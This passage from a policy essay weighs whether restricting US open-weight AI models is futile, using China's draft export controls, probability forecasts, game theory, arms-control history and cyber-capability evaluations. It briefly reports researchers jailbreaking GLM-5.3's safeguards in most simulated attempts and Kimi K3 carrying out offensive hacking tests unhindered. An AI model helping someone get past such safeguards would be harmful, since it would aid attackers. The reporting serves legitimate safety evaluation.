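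Webster also warns against expecting a crackdown merely because a theory of Chinese politics predicts one. He recalls a professor who said American scholars had long waited for China to democratize as if waiting for Godot. His caution is useful, but it applies equally to people who are sure that Beijing will never act.

### The proposal for tiers

Chinese legal scholars have proposed something between a ban and unlimited release. At a May 2026 roundtable held by the Supreme People's Court's intellectual property court, Chen Bing of Nankai University suggested three tiers. Developers of basic, general-purpose technology would only file a notice with the regulator. Frontier technology would face export controls and a security assessment. Developers would in principle not publish core technology that affects national security, or would do so only within strict limits. Huang Li wants a list of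 models that nobody may publish, including any whose weights could help someone work out how to make components of biological or chemical weapons.

These were scholars' ideas and had no legal force. But in late July Yuyuan Tantian, a commentary account of the state broadcaster CCTV, explained the reasoning behind tiers to the public. Cheung and Wang concluded in August that Beijing was moving toward such a system. Two months later the government published a draft that partly supports their conclusion.

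### What Announcement No. 48 does

On 16 October 2026 MOFCOM and the Ministry of Science and Technology proposed adding 40 technologies, 23 of them in AI, to China's export control catalogue. Companies may not export technologies in the catalogue's prohibited category, and need a license to export those in its restricted category. MOFCOM's Announcement No. 48 (2026) opened the draft additions to public comment until 15 November.

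One part took effect immediately, on 16 October. Until the revised catalogue comes into force, anyone who wants to export a technology on the draft list must first register with MOFCOM, and exports that had already begun must be registered too. Exporters must state the technology's sender, recipient, destination, purpose and approximate value. The duty covers transfers of ownership and licenses to use Chinese technology abroad, and publishing a model's weights amounts to licensing it to the whole world. Registration is not an export license, and the announcement's main text contains no procedure for refusing a registration.

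The thresholds for models are in an annex, which Token Runner's *Beijing's Turn* (2026) goes through item by item. A model falls into the restricted category if it meets any one of these tests:

- its training used at least 10^26 computing operations;
- it has at least 2 trillion parameters;
- it ranks in the world's top ten on mainstream public evaluations at the time of export.

The size test is the simplest to apply. Kimi K3, with 2.8 trillion parameters, would meet it, but DeepSeek's V4-Pro, released in April 2026, would not, because it has 1.6 trillion according to China AI Dispatch's *the exit*.

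The computing test probably covers fewer Chinese models. A standard estimate of the operations in a model's main training run is six times the number of parameters it uses for each token (a fragment of text) times the number of tokens in the training data. V4-Pro uses only 49 billion parameters per token, so it would have needed about 340 trillion tokens to reach 10^26 operations. DeepSeek reported using 14.8 trillion for V3, its model from late 2024. Later stages of training add to the total, but they would have to be enormous to bring it to 10^26.

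The ranking test could matter most because it applies to strong models of any size. GLM-5.3 is almost certainly below the size threshold. KIberblick reports that running it takes at least 217 gigabytes, which would be less than one bit per parameter if it had 2 trillion parameters. But it scored 60 on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, which combines many tests. That score ties it with Kimi K3 as the best open model and puts it in the same range as Claude Fable 5. Whether it ranks in the top ten depends on which evaluations count and whether versions of the same model take separate places. A model in the top ten in August may have fallen out by December, so a company could escape this test by waiting.

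Other items on the list could cover a model because of its capabilities. The draft would restrict technology that uses AI to help find software vulnerabilities and prohibit technology that uses AI to generate and mutate malicious code. If officials decided that a general-purpose model fell under the malicious-code item, its developer could not get a license for it. It is unclear whether they would read the item so broadly, but it might let them block a model like GLM-5.3 without restricting other models.

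The draft rules control the export of a model's weights but not the sale of access to it as an online service. Xie and Huang (2026), in *MOFCOM explains its revision of the export catalogue*, report the ministry's statement that companies may offer even a restricted model to foreigners through an API, an app or a website without falling under the rules. Installing that model on machines abroad does fall under them. A company that is undecided about publishing its model would therefore face less paperwork if it kept the model closed, which could reduce the number of open releases even if the ministry never refuses one.

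### How automatic the licenses would be

The announcement does not cover technology that is already public, so the draft would not affect copies of Kimi K3 or GLM-5.3. For new open releases, the ministry's spokesperson promised automatic licensing and other conveniences that would let companies "basically" export as soon as they had filed. According to the longer transcript in CCTV News' *MOFCOM spokesperson answers questions on the export catalogue* (2026), officials consulted the main companies before publishing the draft.

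One reading of this is that the ministry wants to know what leaves the country and has no plan to stop open models. Another is that developers have lost the freedom to publish without asking, even if nobody uses the new power yet. Token Runner stresses that future open releases are not exempt and only qualify for automatic licensing. DIGITIMES's *China's proposed AI export controls target top-ranked foundation models, advanced agents* (2026) describes the draft as a more clearly defined set of restrictions on Chinese AI companies expanding overseas.

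Both readings can be right, because the announcement makes continued releases somewhat more likely in the short run and a sudden stop more practical later. A ministry that promises quick licenses in October is unlikely to refuse many in the following months, and refusing many would embarrass it in front of the companies it consulted. But officials would learn of each covered model before its release, and they could later withdraw automatic licensing from open releases, which is much easier than building a licensing system from nothing during a crisis.

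The draft is also milder than Chen's proposal. Chen wanted a security assessment for frontier releases, but the draft pairs its restricted category with automatic licenses for open releases. Only the draft's prohibited items resemble Chen's top tier.

The first results favored the companies. On 22 October, six days after the announcement, Yuyuan Tantian, the account that had explained the tiers, reported that DeepSeek and the Hong Kong-listed developer MiniMax had registered and completed their open releases and overseas licensing, according to ITHome's *DeepSeek and MiniMax complete registration* (2026). Yicai's *MiniMax completes MOFCOM export registration* (2026) reports that MiniMax told the stock exchange the next day that its registration covered some models it had recently released and some it expected to release. So a company can register a model before releasing it.

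This supports the expectation that releases will continue, but it is a limited test. Companies only have to register technologies on the draft list, so the two companies either had models above a threshold or registered to be safe, and the reports don't make clear which. The reports also come from state media and from a company with an interest in its share price. Kimi K3 and GLM-5.3 came out before the new system existed, so their releases don't test it.

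As of 28 October, Token Runner had found no amended draft or final catalogue on the ministry's pages. After comments closed on 15 November, the ministry could adopt, tighten or soften the draft. A forecast depends most on whether the final catalogue keeps automatic licensing for open releases.

### A worked forecast

The numbers in this forecast are illustrative. They are based on evidence available up to late October 2026, and readers with later news should update them.

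In the roughly 21 months from R1's release to late October 2026, there was no publicly known case of the Chinese government blocking an open release. Suppose the chance of a block is unknown but the same each month, and that every value of that chance seemed equally likely at the outset. After *n* months without a block, the probability of *m* more is then (*n* + 1)/(*n* + *m* + 1). For the 14 months to the end of 2027, this gives a starting estimate of 22/36, or about a 61% chance of no block.

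R1, DeepSeek V4, GLM-5.2, Kimi K3, Qwen 3.8 and GLM-5.3 all came out, so applying the same formula to releases gives a 7/8 chance, or about 88%, that the next such model will too. The two figures measure different things, since one block in 14 months would still leave most releases untouched. Neither accounts for the possibility that officials may have stopped a model without outsiders hearing about it.

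The forecast covers releases in the second half of 2027, both of models above the thresholds and of models below them. In either case, a Chinese developer publishes the weights of a new model at least as capable as Kimi K3. A model is above the thresholds if it meets at least one of the three tests when it comes out. By the second half of 2027, the government might be licensing open releases almost automatically, as the ministry promised. It might instead be reviewing each restricted model in earnest, as Chen proposed, or refusing to let companies publish restricted models at all.

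| Policy in late 2027 | Probability | Release below thresholds | Release above thresholds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Almost automatic licenses | 70% | 98% | 95% |
| Serious review | 20% | 97% | 65% |
| Refusal | 10% | 85% | 5% |
| **Overall** | | **about 97%** | **80%** |

An estimate of 70%, a little above the first base rate, seems fair given the ministry's assurances and the quick registrations. More of the remaining 30% goes to serious review than to refusal because, as Webster argues, officials have milder options than a ban.

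The last column also depends on what companies would do. Suppose four of them can train a model above the thresholds, and under automatic licensing each has a 60% chance of publishing one in those six months. If they decide independently, the chance that at least one publishes is 1 − 0.4⁴, or about 97%. Serious review might cut each company's chance to 25%, which would lower the chance that at least one publishes to 1 − 0.75⁴, or about 68%. The table uses slightly lower figures because the companies share a market and watch one another, so their choices are not independent.

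In the running example, where *D* is 100 and *d* and *i* are zero, an American restriction is worth about 3 if it covers models below the thresholds and 20 if it covers models above them. Restricting ordinary open models is therefore much closer to futile than restricting the strongest ones, at least if China is the only other possible source of such models.

The table leaves out the chance that Chinese companies can't build a model as good as Kimi K3, because Kimi K3 already exists. A stricter question might require a model that matched the best closed American model of six months earlier. If there were a 60% chance that a Chinese company had one, the 80% would fall to 48%. Officials might also treat models with outstanding hacking ability more severely than others. Changing the three policy probabilities to 45%, 30% and 25% for such models gives about 64%.

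A company's decision is often weak evidence about government policy. Suppose one of the four companies offers its next top model only through an API. On the assumptions above, this had a 40% chance under automatic licensing, 75% under serious review and near certainty under refusal. By Bayes' rule, the probabilities of the three policies become about 53%, 28% and 19%, and the forecast for models above the thresholds drops from 80% to about 70%. A final catalogue without automatic licensing for open releases would justify a much larger change, because it would affect every company at once.

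## Finding out whether a rival reacts to what one country does

The 80% forecast assumed current American policy. The influence, *i*, is any change in how Chinese companies and officials would behave if the United States restricted its own open models. Nobody has observed it directly, because America has never restricted the publication of model weights. The closest it came was a January 2025 rule that would have required licenses to export the weights of advanced closed models. Cheung and Wang note that the rule did not apply to published weights, and that the government withdrew it two days before it was to take effect. Estimates of *i* therefore rely on China's responses to other American policies, the reasons Chinese developers and officials give, and older cases in which one country acted first.

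### Three patterns of reaction

China might ignore an American restriction. Its companies would publish the same models on the same dates, and *i* would be zero.

China might instead move in the same direction as America. Chinese officials could copy the American rules, or feel safer holding models back once America did. In either case, *i* would be positive.

Chinese companies might instead publish more to win over users whom American companies no longer supplied, in which case *i* would be negative.

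Several of these reactions can happen at once. China's Ministry of Commerce might tighten its licensing while a start-up in Beijing hurries to publish, and *i* is the net result. Supporters of subsidies for American open models also need an estimate of *i*. If Chinese companies publish to fill a gap, good American models would shrink that gap and might reduce Chinese releases. Subsidies would instead lead to more Chinese releases if China moves in the same direction as America.

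### What would count as evidence

Suppose America restricts open releases and China blocks one of its own three months later. The block wouldn't prove that China was reacting to American policy, because it might have happened anyway. Suppose a forecaster had initially given a 60% chance that China ignores American policy, 20% that it moves the same way and 20% that it moves the opposite way. Suppose also that the chance of a block in those three months was 30% if China ignores American policy, 60% if it moves the same way and 10% if it moves the opposite way. After the block, Bayes' rule gives about 56% for ignoring, 38% for moving the same way and 6% for moving the opposite way. The probability that China moves the same way has nearly doubled, but it is still most likely that China ignores American policy.

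Two governments can also act one after the other because of a common cause. If a new model frightens both, the slower one will seem to be reacting to the faster one. And a reaction can come before the policy that causes it, as when a company releases a model early because it expects a ban.

Better evidence would show a difference that only American policy explains. Internal records from before a decision would help most, but outsiders rarely see them. A policy also affects some companies more than others. If a chip shortage makes Chinese firms release their models openly, the firms with the fewest chips should release the most. Coincidence would also be less likely if America dropped a restriction and Chinese behavior then changed back.

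### Llama and distillation

Chinese developers once benefited a great deal from American open models. Meta gave approved researchers the weights of its first Llama model in February 2023, and the weights leaked within about a week. It released Llama 2 that July and allowed most commercial uses. DeepSeek acknowledged that the design of its first language model largely followed Llama's. In November 2023, developers noticed that Yi-34B, from the Chinese start-up 01.AI, had Llama's structure with two components renamed. The company said it had trained the weights itself and promised to restore the original names.

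An American restriction in early 2023 would therefore probably have slowed Chinese open models, a case of positive influence. But these companies mostly copied a design that Meta had described in a paper, and a ban on publishing weights would have left the paper available.

Since then the borrowing has largely reversed. Developers have made more than 100,000 derivatives of Alibaba's Qwen models on Hugging Face, according to Cheung and Wang. Singapore's national AI program, which previously used models from Meta and Google, built a recent model on Qwen. Restricting American open models now would take little away from Chinese developers, who already have better ones.

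Distillation, or training on another model's outputs, continues, but mostly from closed models. In February 2026, Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of conducting more than 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. A restriction on open releases would not have prevented this, and would matter only if American developers were about to release an open model as good as their closed ones. Anyone with the weights can generate unlimited answers without an account that could be banned. They can also see the probability the model gave to each possible next word, which makes distillation more efficient.

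Tighter checks on who uses closed models could therefore do more to lower *p* than limits on open ones.

### Chips

China will make a comparable release only if a Chinese company can build the model and chooses to publish it. American chip controls make it less likely that a company can build one, but they may make a company that does more likely to publish it. A company without enough chips to serve many customers gives up less revenue by publishing, and foreign cloud companies with better hardware can then run the model for users the company could not have served.

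China does have a shortage of computing power, although estimates of its size vary. Cheung and Wang report that DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, told investors in May 2026 that China had only 5% of America's computing power. Gomes cites Epoch AI figures for 2025 that imply about 20%. Liang also said that it takes four Huawei chips to match one from Nvidia. In February 2025, weeks after R1 came out, DeepSeek temporarily stopped selling API credit because it was short of servers.

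Companies short of chips probably give up less by releasing their models openly, but the shortage alone probably doesn't cause them to do so. ByteDance and Alibaba, which have large computing resources, have kept some of their best models closed, while start-ups with fewer chips have mostly published theirs. That pattern fits the chip explanation, but start-ups also need fame more than Alibaba does. Liang told a Chinese interviewer in 2024 that publishing was more a matter of culture than of commerce, and that it earned a company respect and attracted talent. The timing also fits the chip explanation badly, since America's broad chip controls date from October 2022 and Zhipu turned to open release only after R1's success in 2025.

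Even so, the effect could be large enough to reverse the sign of *i* for chip controls. Suppose that without the controls, a Chinese company has an 80% chance of being able to build a certain model and a 60% chance of publishing it if it can. The chance of an open release is then 48%. If the controls cut the chance of being able to build the model to 60% and raise the chance of publishing it to 70%, the chance of an open release falls to 42%. If they raise the chance of publishing to 90% instead, the chance of an open release rises to 54%.

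The United States tightened the controls again in November 2026, including for overseas data centers where Chinese companies rent computing power, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that Chinese companies were ordering few of Nvidia's H200s, the best chips they may buy under license, because China was trying to build its own. If that is right, part of the shortage is China's choice and would continue even if American policy changed.

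### Customers whom closed American models leave behind

One argument is that restraint opens a market for the rival, because some customers cannot or will not use closed American models, for reasons such as privacy or cost. If American companies offer them no good open model, they can use a Chinese one. Cheung and Wang record that downloads of Chinese open models passed those of American ones for the first time in 2025.

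That shows Chinese companies winning users, but it does not show that they published because Americans had held back, which is the only thing that would make *i* negative. If Qwen would have come out anyway, the loss of users to China is a harm the restriction causes even when the rival releases, so it belongs in *d*.

OpenAI's release of gpt-oss-120b in August 2025 was a rough test of whether Chinese companies react to American open models. If they published mainly to fill a gap, they should have published less once a strong American open model was available. They did not publish less, and by December many Chinese releases ranked above gpt-oss-120b. One model may have been too small a change to matter, and Chinese companies may even have published more in order to beat it. Still, the result gives little support to the idea that American open models lead Chinese companies to release fewer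 of their own.

American customers distrust services run from China, which Zhipu gave as a reason for opening its models. This distrust also suggests that Chinese companies react only weakly to what American companies release, because a company that must publish its weights to reach those customers must do so whether or not American companies publish theirs. Chinese companies would gain more from publishing if American companies published less, but those that already publish nearly everything could not publish much more, although Alibaba could.

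### Beijing and American control over the strongest models

A rival might also imitate American restraint. On 2 June 2026, President Trump signed an order creating a voluntary program in which the government tests powerful new models thirty days before their public release. *Trump's AI Order Won't Stymie U.S. Competition with China* (Sheehan, 2026) describes the order as a response to the hacking abilities of models such as Anthropic's Mythos. China's Ministry of Commerce began its talks with AI companies that month. *Beijing considers limiting access to advanced models* (Trivium China, 2026) suggests that Chinese officials had seen Washington work with developers to control dangerous models, and that "Beijing wants a similar function".

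Since 2023, China has required developers to register generative models and test them with thousands of questions on sensitive topics before offering them to the public. But those rules mainly control what Chinese users can read. In July, Trivium China found no standard procedure that let regulators block a model before release or decide who could have it. The October 2026 registration system partly filled that gap.

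The order of events is equally consistent with imitation and with a common cause. Mythos alarmed people in both Washington and Beijing, so Chinese officials might have wanted new powers even if the US government had done nothing. Trivium China presents its explanation as probable, and Announcement No. 48 doesn't establish whether it is correct.

Trivium China also describes a danger that could give American restraint a more direct effect on China's decision. If China publishes a model as good at hacking as Mythos, Americans who lack access to their own country's best models could use it to attack China, or to attack other countries that might then blame Beijing. A Chinese release adds little to either danger while a comparable American model is freely available, but if America withholds its own, the Chinese model becomes the attackers' best option. This is the most convincing reason to expect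 a positive *i*, though it applies only to models with dangerous abilities. Its effect seems limited so far, since Zhipu published GLM-5.3 in late August despite that model's hacking scores.

### What the two governments have agreed

Talks could change China's behavior without either country going first. *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests* (Chow, 2026) reports that the two governments agreed to a new round of talks on AI safety at a summit in Beijing in May 2026. Former American officials argue in the article that Washington would learn about China's progress and weaknesses from such talks. That knowledge would improve a forecast of *p* even if the talks did not change China's behavior.

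At their September summit in Washington, China and the United States agreed to hold a regular dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI, meeting next in November, and to set up a channel for communicating about AI incidents. Xinhua's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026) lists these commitments seventh of eight. The White House announced the same commitments but called the technology "super intelligence", the president's preferred term. It said China had agreed to this name, though China's own text uses "AI" throughout.

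Neither government's account of these commitments mentions open models. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, writes that it was unclear which incidents would justify using the channel or what each side would have to tell the other. Kelly, Mishra and Murphy (2026), in *Before the first AI crisis*, wrote that the summit had ended without a formal AI agreement. The White House published its list after they wrote, but their description still holds because both items are promises to talk. ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026) also reports no major breakthroughs, although some analysts valued the working groups for making cooperation less dependent on the two leaders.

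An incident channel is especially poorly suited to open models, because copies will have spread by the time one government calls the other about a dangerous release. Abiri, in a November article for the Chinese news outlet Caixin, argues that the talks should next cover what developers must do before they release a powerful system. Bessent seemed to be heading that way. According to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026), he expected the two sides to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release. But in September Trump had said he was reluctant to add new guardrails because he wanted to preserve America's lead.

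When the leaders met again in Shenzhen in November, the result Bessent emphasized was an agreement that humans should always take part in military decisions that use AI. The agreement shows the two governments can accept a limit, at least in words, while competing hard. But it concerns how armies use AI and gives a Chinese company no reason to publish less.

### How a belief about the rival can make itself true

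Both governments have treated calls for restraint as the other side's trick, and each side's suspicion gives the other a reason not to hold back. In September, Trump dismissed fears of an AI catastrophe as a "sick conspiracy" to help China. ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) reports that Chinese officials and state-backed media accused Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, of spreading fear to help America.

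Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* describes how one country's policy can affect a rival's. The Trump administration opened its AI plan, published in the summer of 2025, by saying that America was racing for global dominance. At a meeting in Shanghai, a Chinese participant said the plan made things very hard for people in China arguing for safety guardrails. If they lose the argument, China becomes less cautious, and Americans who expected that will feel they were right. The evidence is a single remark, relayed by an American researcher who was present, but the mechanism is plausible.

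The belief can also be wrong from the start. In 2017 OpenAI's Sam Altman told American intelligence officials that China had begun an "AGI Manhattan Project", a crash program to build human-level AI. One of the officials later concluded that Altman was making a sales pitch. Trump canceled the first version of his testing order hours before the signing ceremony, saying he didn't want to endanger America's lead over China. Sheehan replies that China had the world's most burdensome AI rules in the years when it largely caught up.

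Game theorists use the stag hunt to show how two countries that both want restraint can fail to get it. Two hunters can catch a stag only by working together, but either can leave to catch a hare alone. Suppose America and China must each decide whether to allow the release of a dangerous class of model. The table gives America's payoffs, and China's are the same with the roles reversed.

| | China holds back | China releases |
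|---|---|---|
| America holds back | 10 | 0 |
| America releases | 7 | 4 |

Let *q* be the probability that China holds back. If America holds back too, the result is worth 10*q* to America on average. If America releases, the result is worth 7*q* + 4(1 − *q*), or 4 + 3*q*. Holding back is better for America only if 10*q* is greater than 4 + 3*q*, so *q* must be above 4/7, or about 57%.

Both countries do best when both hold back, and neither gains by releasing alone, which is worth 7 rather than 10. But if each thinks the other has a 50% chance of holding back, releasing is worth 5.5 and holding back only 5. Both release and get 4, and each takes the other's release as proof that it was never going to hold back. If each puts the chance at 60%, holding back is worth 6 and releasing 5.8, so both hold back and again think they judged the other correctly. The countries' aims are the same in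 both cases, and only their expectations of each other differ.

Reassurance therefore helps in a stag hunt, as does protecting a country that holds back alone. If better defenses raised the payoff for holding back alone from 0 to 2, the required probability would fall from 57% to 40%.

If the payoff for releasing alone rises from 7 to 12, releasing is worth 12*q* + 4(1 − *q*), or 4 + 8*q*, which exceeds 10*q* for every possible *q*. Each country then does better by releasing, whatever it expects the other to do, even though both would still prefer mutual restraint to mutual release. This is a prisoner's dilemma, and reassurance no longer helps, because a country certain that the other will hold back still gains 2 by releasing.

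Something has to change the payoffs, and MacCarthy's proposal to make access to the American market depend on safety rules would be one way to do it. If losing that market lowered China's payoff from releasing alone by 3, to 9, China would hold back if it thought the chance of America holding back was above 80%. Repeating the choice can also help. If countries choose again with every generation of models, and one release ends all later cooperation, a country that releases gets 12 once and 4 from each later generation, instead of 10 every time. Holding back is then better if the country values each generation at more than a quarter of the one before. This reasoning would fail if a release caused a catastrophe, since later restraint could not undo it.

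Which game describes open models probably depends on the model. Cheung and Wang quote the legal scholar Zhang Huibin, who argues that countries using Chinese models will also accept Chinese technical standards. China gains the most influence this way when America releases nothing, so for ordinary strong models it may well prefer releasing alone to mutual restraint. For a model that could help somebody make a pathogen, influence abroad is small compensation for the danger, and the stag hunt fits better. One government may also simply prefer that both release, in which case its rival's restraint would not lead it to hold back.

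### Biological weapons, 1969

On 25 November 1969, President Nixon announced that the United States would give up biological weapons, destroy its stocks and limit its research to defense. He did not make this conditional on what the Soviet Union did. In *A Farewell to Germs* (2002), the historian Jonathan Tucker traces the decision to public anger over chemical weapons, a review that found germ weapons had little military use, and scientists' advice. Matthew Meselson, a Harvard biologist, had argued that it was not in the interest of a country with nuclear weapons to pioneer a cheap weapon that poorer countries could copy.

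The Soviet Union publicly moved the same way, accepting the 1972 treaty banning biological weapons, which came into force in 1975. But it secretly made its own program much larger, eventually employing tens of thousands of people. Anthrax from a military plant in Sverdlovsk killed at least 66 people in 1979, and Russia didn't admit until 1992 that the program had continued.

Milton Leitenberg and Raymond Zilinskas, in *The Soviet Biological Weapons Program* (2012), attribute much of the expansion to scientists who persuaded the leadership that genetic engineering offered new weapons. If so, the expansion was largely independent of Nixon's decision. Ken Alibek, a senior official of the program who later moved to America, recalled that he and his colleagues assumed the Americans had kept their program and hidden it better. Raymond Garthoff, a former American diplomat, has suggested that double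 agents encouraged this mistake by passing Moscow false reports of a secret American program.

Meselson's reasoning resembles the case for not publishing a dangerous model, since in both a leading country avoids doing the hard work for others. But an agreement not to publish would be far easier to check than the 1972 treaty, because America would notice if a Chinese company published weights worldwide, whereas the Soviet Union could hide a laboratory. A violation would, however, be impossible to reverse.

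### Plutonium, 1977

Reprocessing separates plutonium from used reactor fuel. The plutonium can fuel reactors again but can also go into bombs, as India showed with a nuclear test in 1974. In April 1977 President Carter indefinitely deferred commercial reprocessing in the United States, continuing a policy President Ford had begun. He hoped other countries would reconsider reprocessing too.

France, Britain and Japan went ahead with reprocessing nuclear fuel despite the American deferral. France expanded its plant at La Hague, and Britain approved a large new one at Windscale in 1978. Japan needed American consent to reprocess fuel from the United States, and obtained it for its Tokai plant after negotiations in 1977. All three worried about energy supplies and expected uranium to become scarce. Foreign utilities, including Japanese ones, also paid much of the cost of the French and British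 plants. President Reagan lifted the deferral in 1981, but no company built a commercial plant in the United States, because reprocessing was unprofitable.

Carter was also trying to stop reprocessing from spreading to new countries, so these reactions don't show on their own that restraint fails. France canceled the sale of a reprocessing plant to Pakistan in 1978, and Japan is now the only country without nuclear weapons that reprocesses fuel commercially or is building a plant to do so. Frank von Hippel, an American physicist who has long opposed reprocessing, thinks the American example helped limit the spread. Pressure on buyers and sellers, cheap uranium and the failure of new reactor types surely helped too, and the effects are hard to separate.

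Of the three cases, this one is most like the market for open models. Several suppliers had their own commercial reasons, which the leading country's restraint did not change. But a reprocessing plant takes years to build and its owner can guard the plutonium, so there was time to bargain with each new entrant, whereas anyone can download a published model at once. America also had legal rights over the fuel it had supplied, but it has none over Chinese weights.

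### Short-range nuclear weapons, 1991

On 27 September 1991, President Bush announced that the United States would withdraw its ground-launched short-range nuclear weapons from around the world and remove short-range nuclear weapons from its surface ships and attack submarines. It would also take its strategic bombers off alert. Bush phoned Mikhail Gorbachev before the speech and publicly asked the Soviet Union to take similar steps. Gorbachev responded eight days later by announcing closely matching steps and some additions, including a one-year halt to nuclear testing.

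Of the three cases, this one gives the strongest evidence that one country's restraint led a rival to show restraint too. The reply came quickly, referred to the American steps and matched them item by item. But the two leaders also had a common reason to act, because the failed coup in Moscow that August had made both worry about who controlled thousands of Soviet warheads. Susan Koch's *The Presidential Nuclear Initiatives of 1991–1992* (2012) stresses this worry and the advantage of acting faster than a negotiated treaty would allow. The two governments had also signed major arms control treaties in 1987 and July 1991, so each had some reason to believe the other. The 1991 pledges included no inspections, and American officials later complained that Russia had not carried out all of its part.

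Bush risked little by going first, because he could have sent the weapons back if Gorbachev had refused. A country that delays publishing a model also risks little, because it can publish later. It cannot undo a release that its rival makes in the meantime, but if the rival was going to release anyway, the delay did not cause the resulting loss. The other side's motive is harder to reproduce, because Gorbachev already wanted to remove many of those weapons, whereas Chinese companies want to publish their models.

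### Putting a figure on influence

These cases and channels suggest that China would most likely ignore an American restriction that simply took effect. For models with dangerous abilities, a reasonable guess might be a 65% chance that China ignores it, a 20% chance that China moves the same way and lowers *p* by 0.15, and a 15% chance that it moves the opposite way and raises *p* by 0.1. The average influence is then 0.03 − 0.015, or 0.015. With *G* at 100, that adds 1.5 to the value of the restriction, which is small compared with the 20 that comes from uncertainty about above-threshold models when *D* is 100.

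The way a government introduces the restriction could matter more. If Washington followed Bush's method, it would tell Beijing in advance, limit the policy to a few dangerous abilities, hold its own models back for a fixed period and say which Chinese steps would lead it to extend that period. If this raised the chance that China moves the same way to 35% and cut the chance that it moves the opposite way to 10%, the average influence would be 0.0525 − 0.01 = 0.0425, nearly three times as much.

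## What national policy changes if the rival releases anyway

Suppose China is certain to make a comparable release and nothing America does will affect it. The value of an American policy then depends only on the residual effect, *d*. The futility argument requires *d* to be zero, which would require the Chinese model to arrive as early as the American one, be as good at whatever people are worried about, and be as welcome to users. Testers have measured the first two, at least for hacking.

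### How much later the Chinese model comes

*How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) compares each open-weight model with the first publicly available closed model to reach its score on an index of general ability. Kimi K3.1 Pro, whose weights Moonshot published on 4 November 2026, matched a closed model released 64 days earlier. The lag had been 95 days for Kimi K3 and 130 for DeepSeek R1. The lag grows until someone publishes a better open model, so by 3 December K3.1 Pro was 93 days behind. Closed developers may also have reached these scores privately before releasing their models.

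UK AISI estimated in July 2026 that open models were four to seven months behind closed ones in hacking, down from six to ten months for most of 2025. It gave each model five attempts at each of 70 short tasks, from ones a data analyst might manage to ones that call for ten years' experience, then looked for the earlier closed model with about the same success rate. GLM-5.2, an open model released in June, did about as well as Claude Opus 4.6, which was four months older. In longer simulated attacks on a company network, it got only as far as Claude Opus 4.5, which was almost seven months older. The institute trusts the short tasks more because it has few simulated networks, and a model may stall in them because of poor long-range planning rather than poor hacking. It also made no special effort to get the best out of the open models, so it may have slightly underestimated them.

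Later estimates are similar. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* gives that figure for GLM-5.3 on an Epoch AI index. In December, AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) compared K3.1 Pro with a closed model from June on three new and better-defended networks and found them about equal, which is a lag of five months. So the lag has hardly changed since the summer, but the models people can download have become far more capable.

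All these figures depend on the choice of tests. *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (Cloutier, Kan and colleagues, 2026) warns against using one set of benchmarks for models from different periods, since people design each benchmark around the models available at the time. UK AISI adds that its hacking results are not evidence about other abilities. This is a serious limitation because the case for restricting open models is strongest in biology.

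### What testers found in Kimi K3

Measuring the lag in months also doesn't show how much the weaker model can do. UK AISI and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), tested Kimi K3 together in July 2026. They published the results as *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), four days before Moonshot uploaded the weights.

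One of their tests, ExploitBench, gives a model 41 known flaws in the software that runs web code in Chrome. The score depends on how far the model gets toward a working attack. Kimi K3 scored 32%, against 24% for GLM-5.2. But Kimi K3 never reached the final stage, where an attacker can run any code on the target. The best American models reached it in 20 of the 41 cases on average.

In the other test, the model has to carry out a 32-step attack on a simulated company network, which would take a human expert about 20 hours. Kimi K3 completed 17 steps on average, and the best American models completed 28.5. Kimi K3 finished the whole attack in one of ten attempts, whereas the strongest closed models did so in six or seven. The network had no active defenders, and the model started with a foothold inside it, so the one success shows only that Kimi K3 can sometimes break into small, poorly protected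 systems.

Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting any of this. The testers had switched off the American models' safeguards to compare the models at their most capable. A criminal using the public American services has to get past those safeguards, so for that person the American models' lead over Kimi K3 is smaller than in these tests, and Kimi K3 might even be the better tool. The results are preliminary, and the overall estimate of Kimi K3's hacking ability rests on ExploitBench alone. But Irregular's *Assessing Kimi K3 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks* also found the best closed models clearly ahead on the hardest tasks, mainly because they were better at keeping a long operation going.

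Kimi K3 was about three months behind the best American models in general ability, but it was no substitute for them in the most serious attacks. Whether it was a comparable release depends on whether general ability or usefulness in those attacks is what matters.

### What a few months are worth to defenders

The lag gives defenders time to use a strong closed model before attackers get a similar open one. In April 2026, Anthropic limited Claude Mythos Preview to selected organizations, which used it to find more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in important software, according to *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026). GLM-5.3 came out in late August. Fasano and colleagues, who work at Anthropic, used simple techniques to get past its safeguards in 64% to 100% of simulated attempts. They grant that defenders can use GLM-5.3 too.

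A known vulnerability stays dangerous until users install the fix, so the value of a delay depends on how quickly they do so. Suppose defenders with early access remove half of the remaining flaws every three months. They will have removed about 60% after four months and about 80% after seven. If removing half takes two years, as it might with rarely updated hospital equipment, they will have removed only 11% after four months and 18% after seven.

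Publishing a fix can help attackers by showing them where the flaw was. In *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits*, Ament, Edelman and Barry (2026) found that GLM-5.3 could use fixes for the Firefox browser to build exploits before users had received the fixes, but it failed against Chrome. For software that updates slowly, using a head start to find flaws may therefore achieve little unless the maker also ships fixes faster.

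Even if defenders do nothing, a five-month delay helps somewhat against ordinary crime, because it prevents the thefts a new tool would have made possible in those months. It helps less against a single catastrophe. If someone wants to start an epidemic and can wait, the delay only moves the date, unless defenses improve in the meantime. Five months is about 14% of the time needed for a three-year program of vaccines and air filtration.

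The delay is worth nothing if defenders don't get the better model during it and attackers have no use for the weaker one until later anyway. A restriction on open models creates a delay only when an American developer would otherwise have published something better than the best Chinese open model. Anthropic would never have published the weights of Mythos, so no such restriction caused the head start in 2026.

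### Restricting American releases

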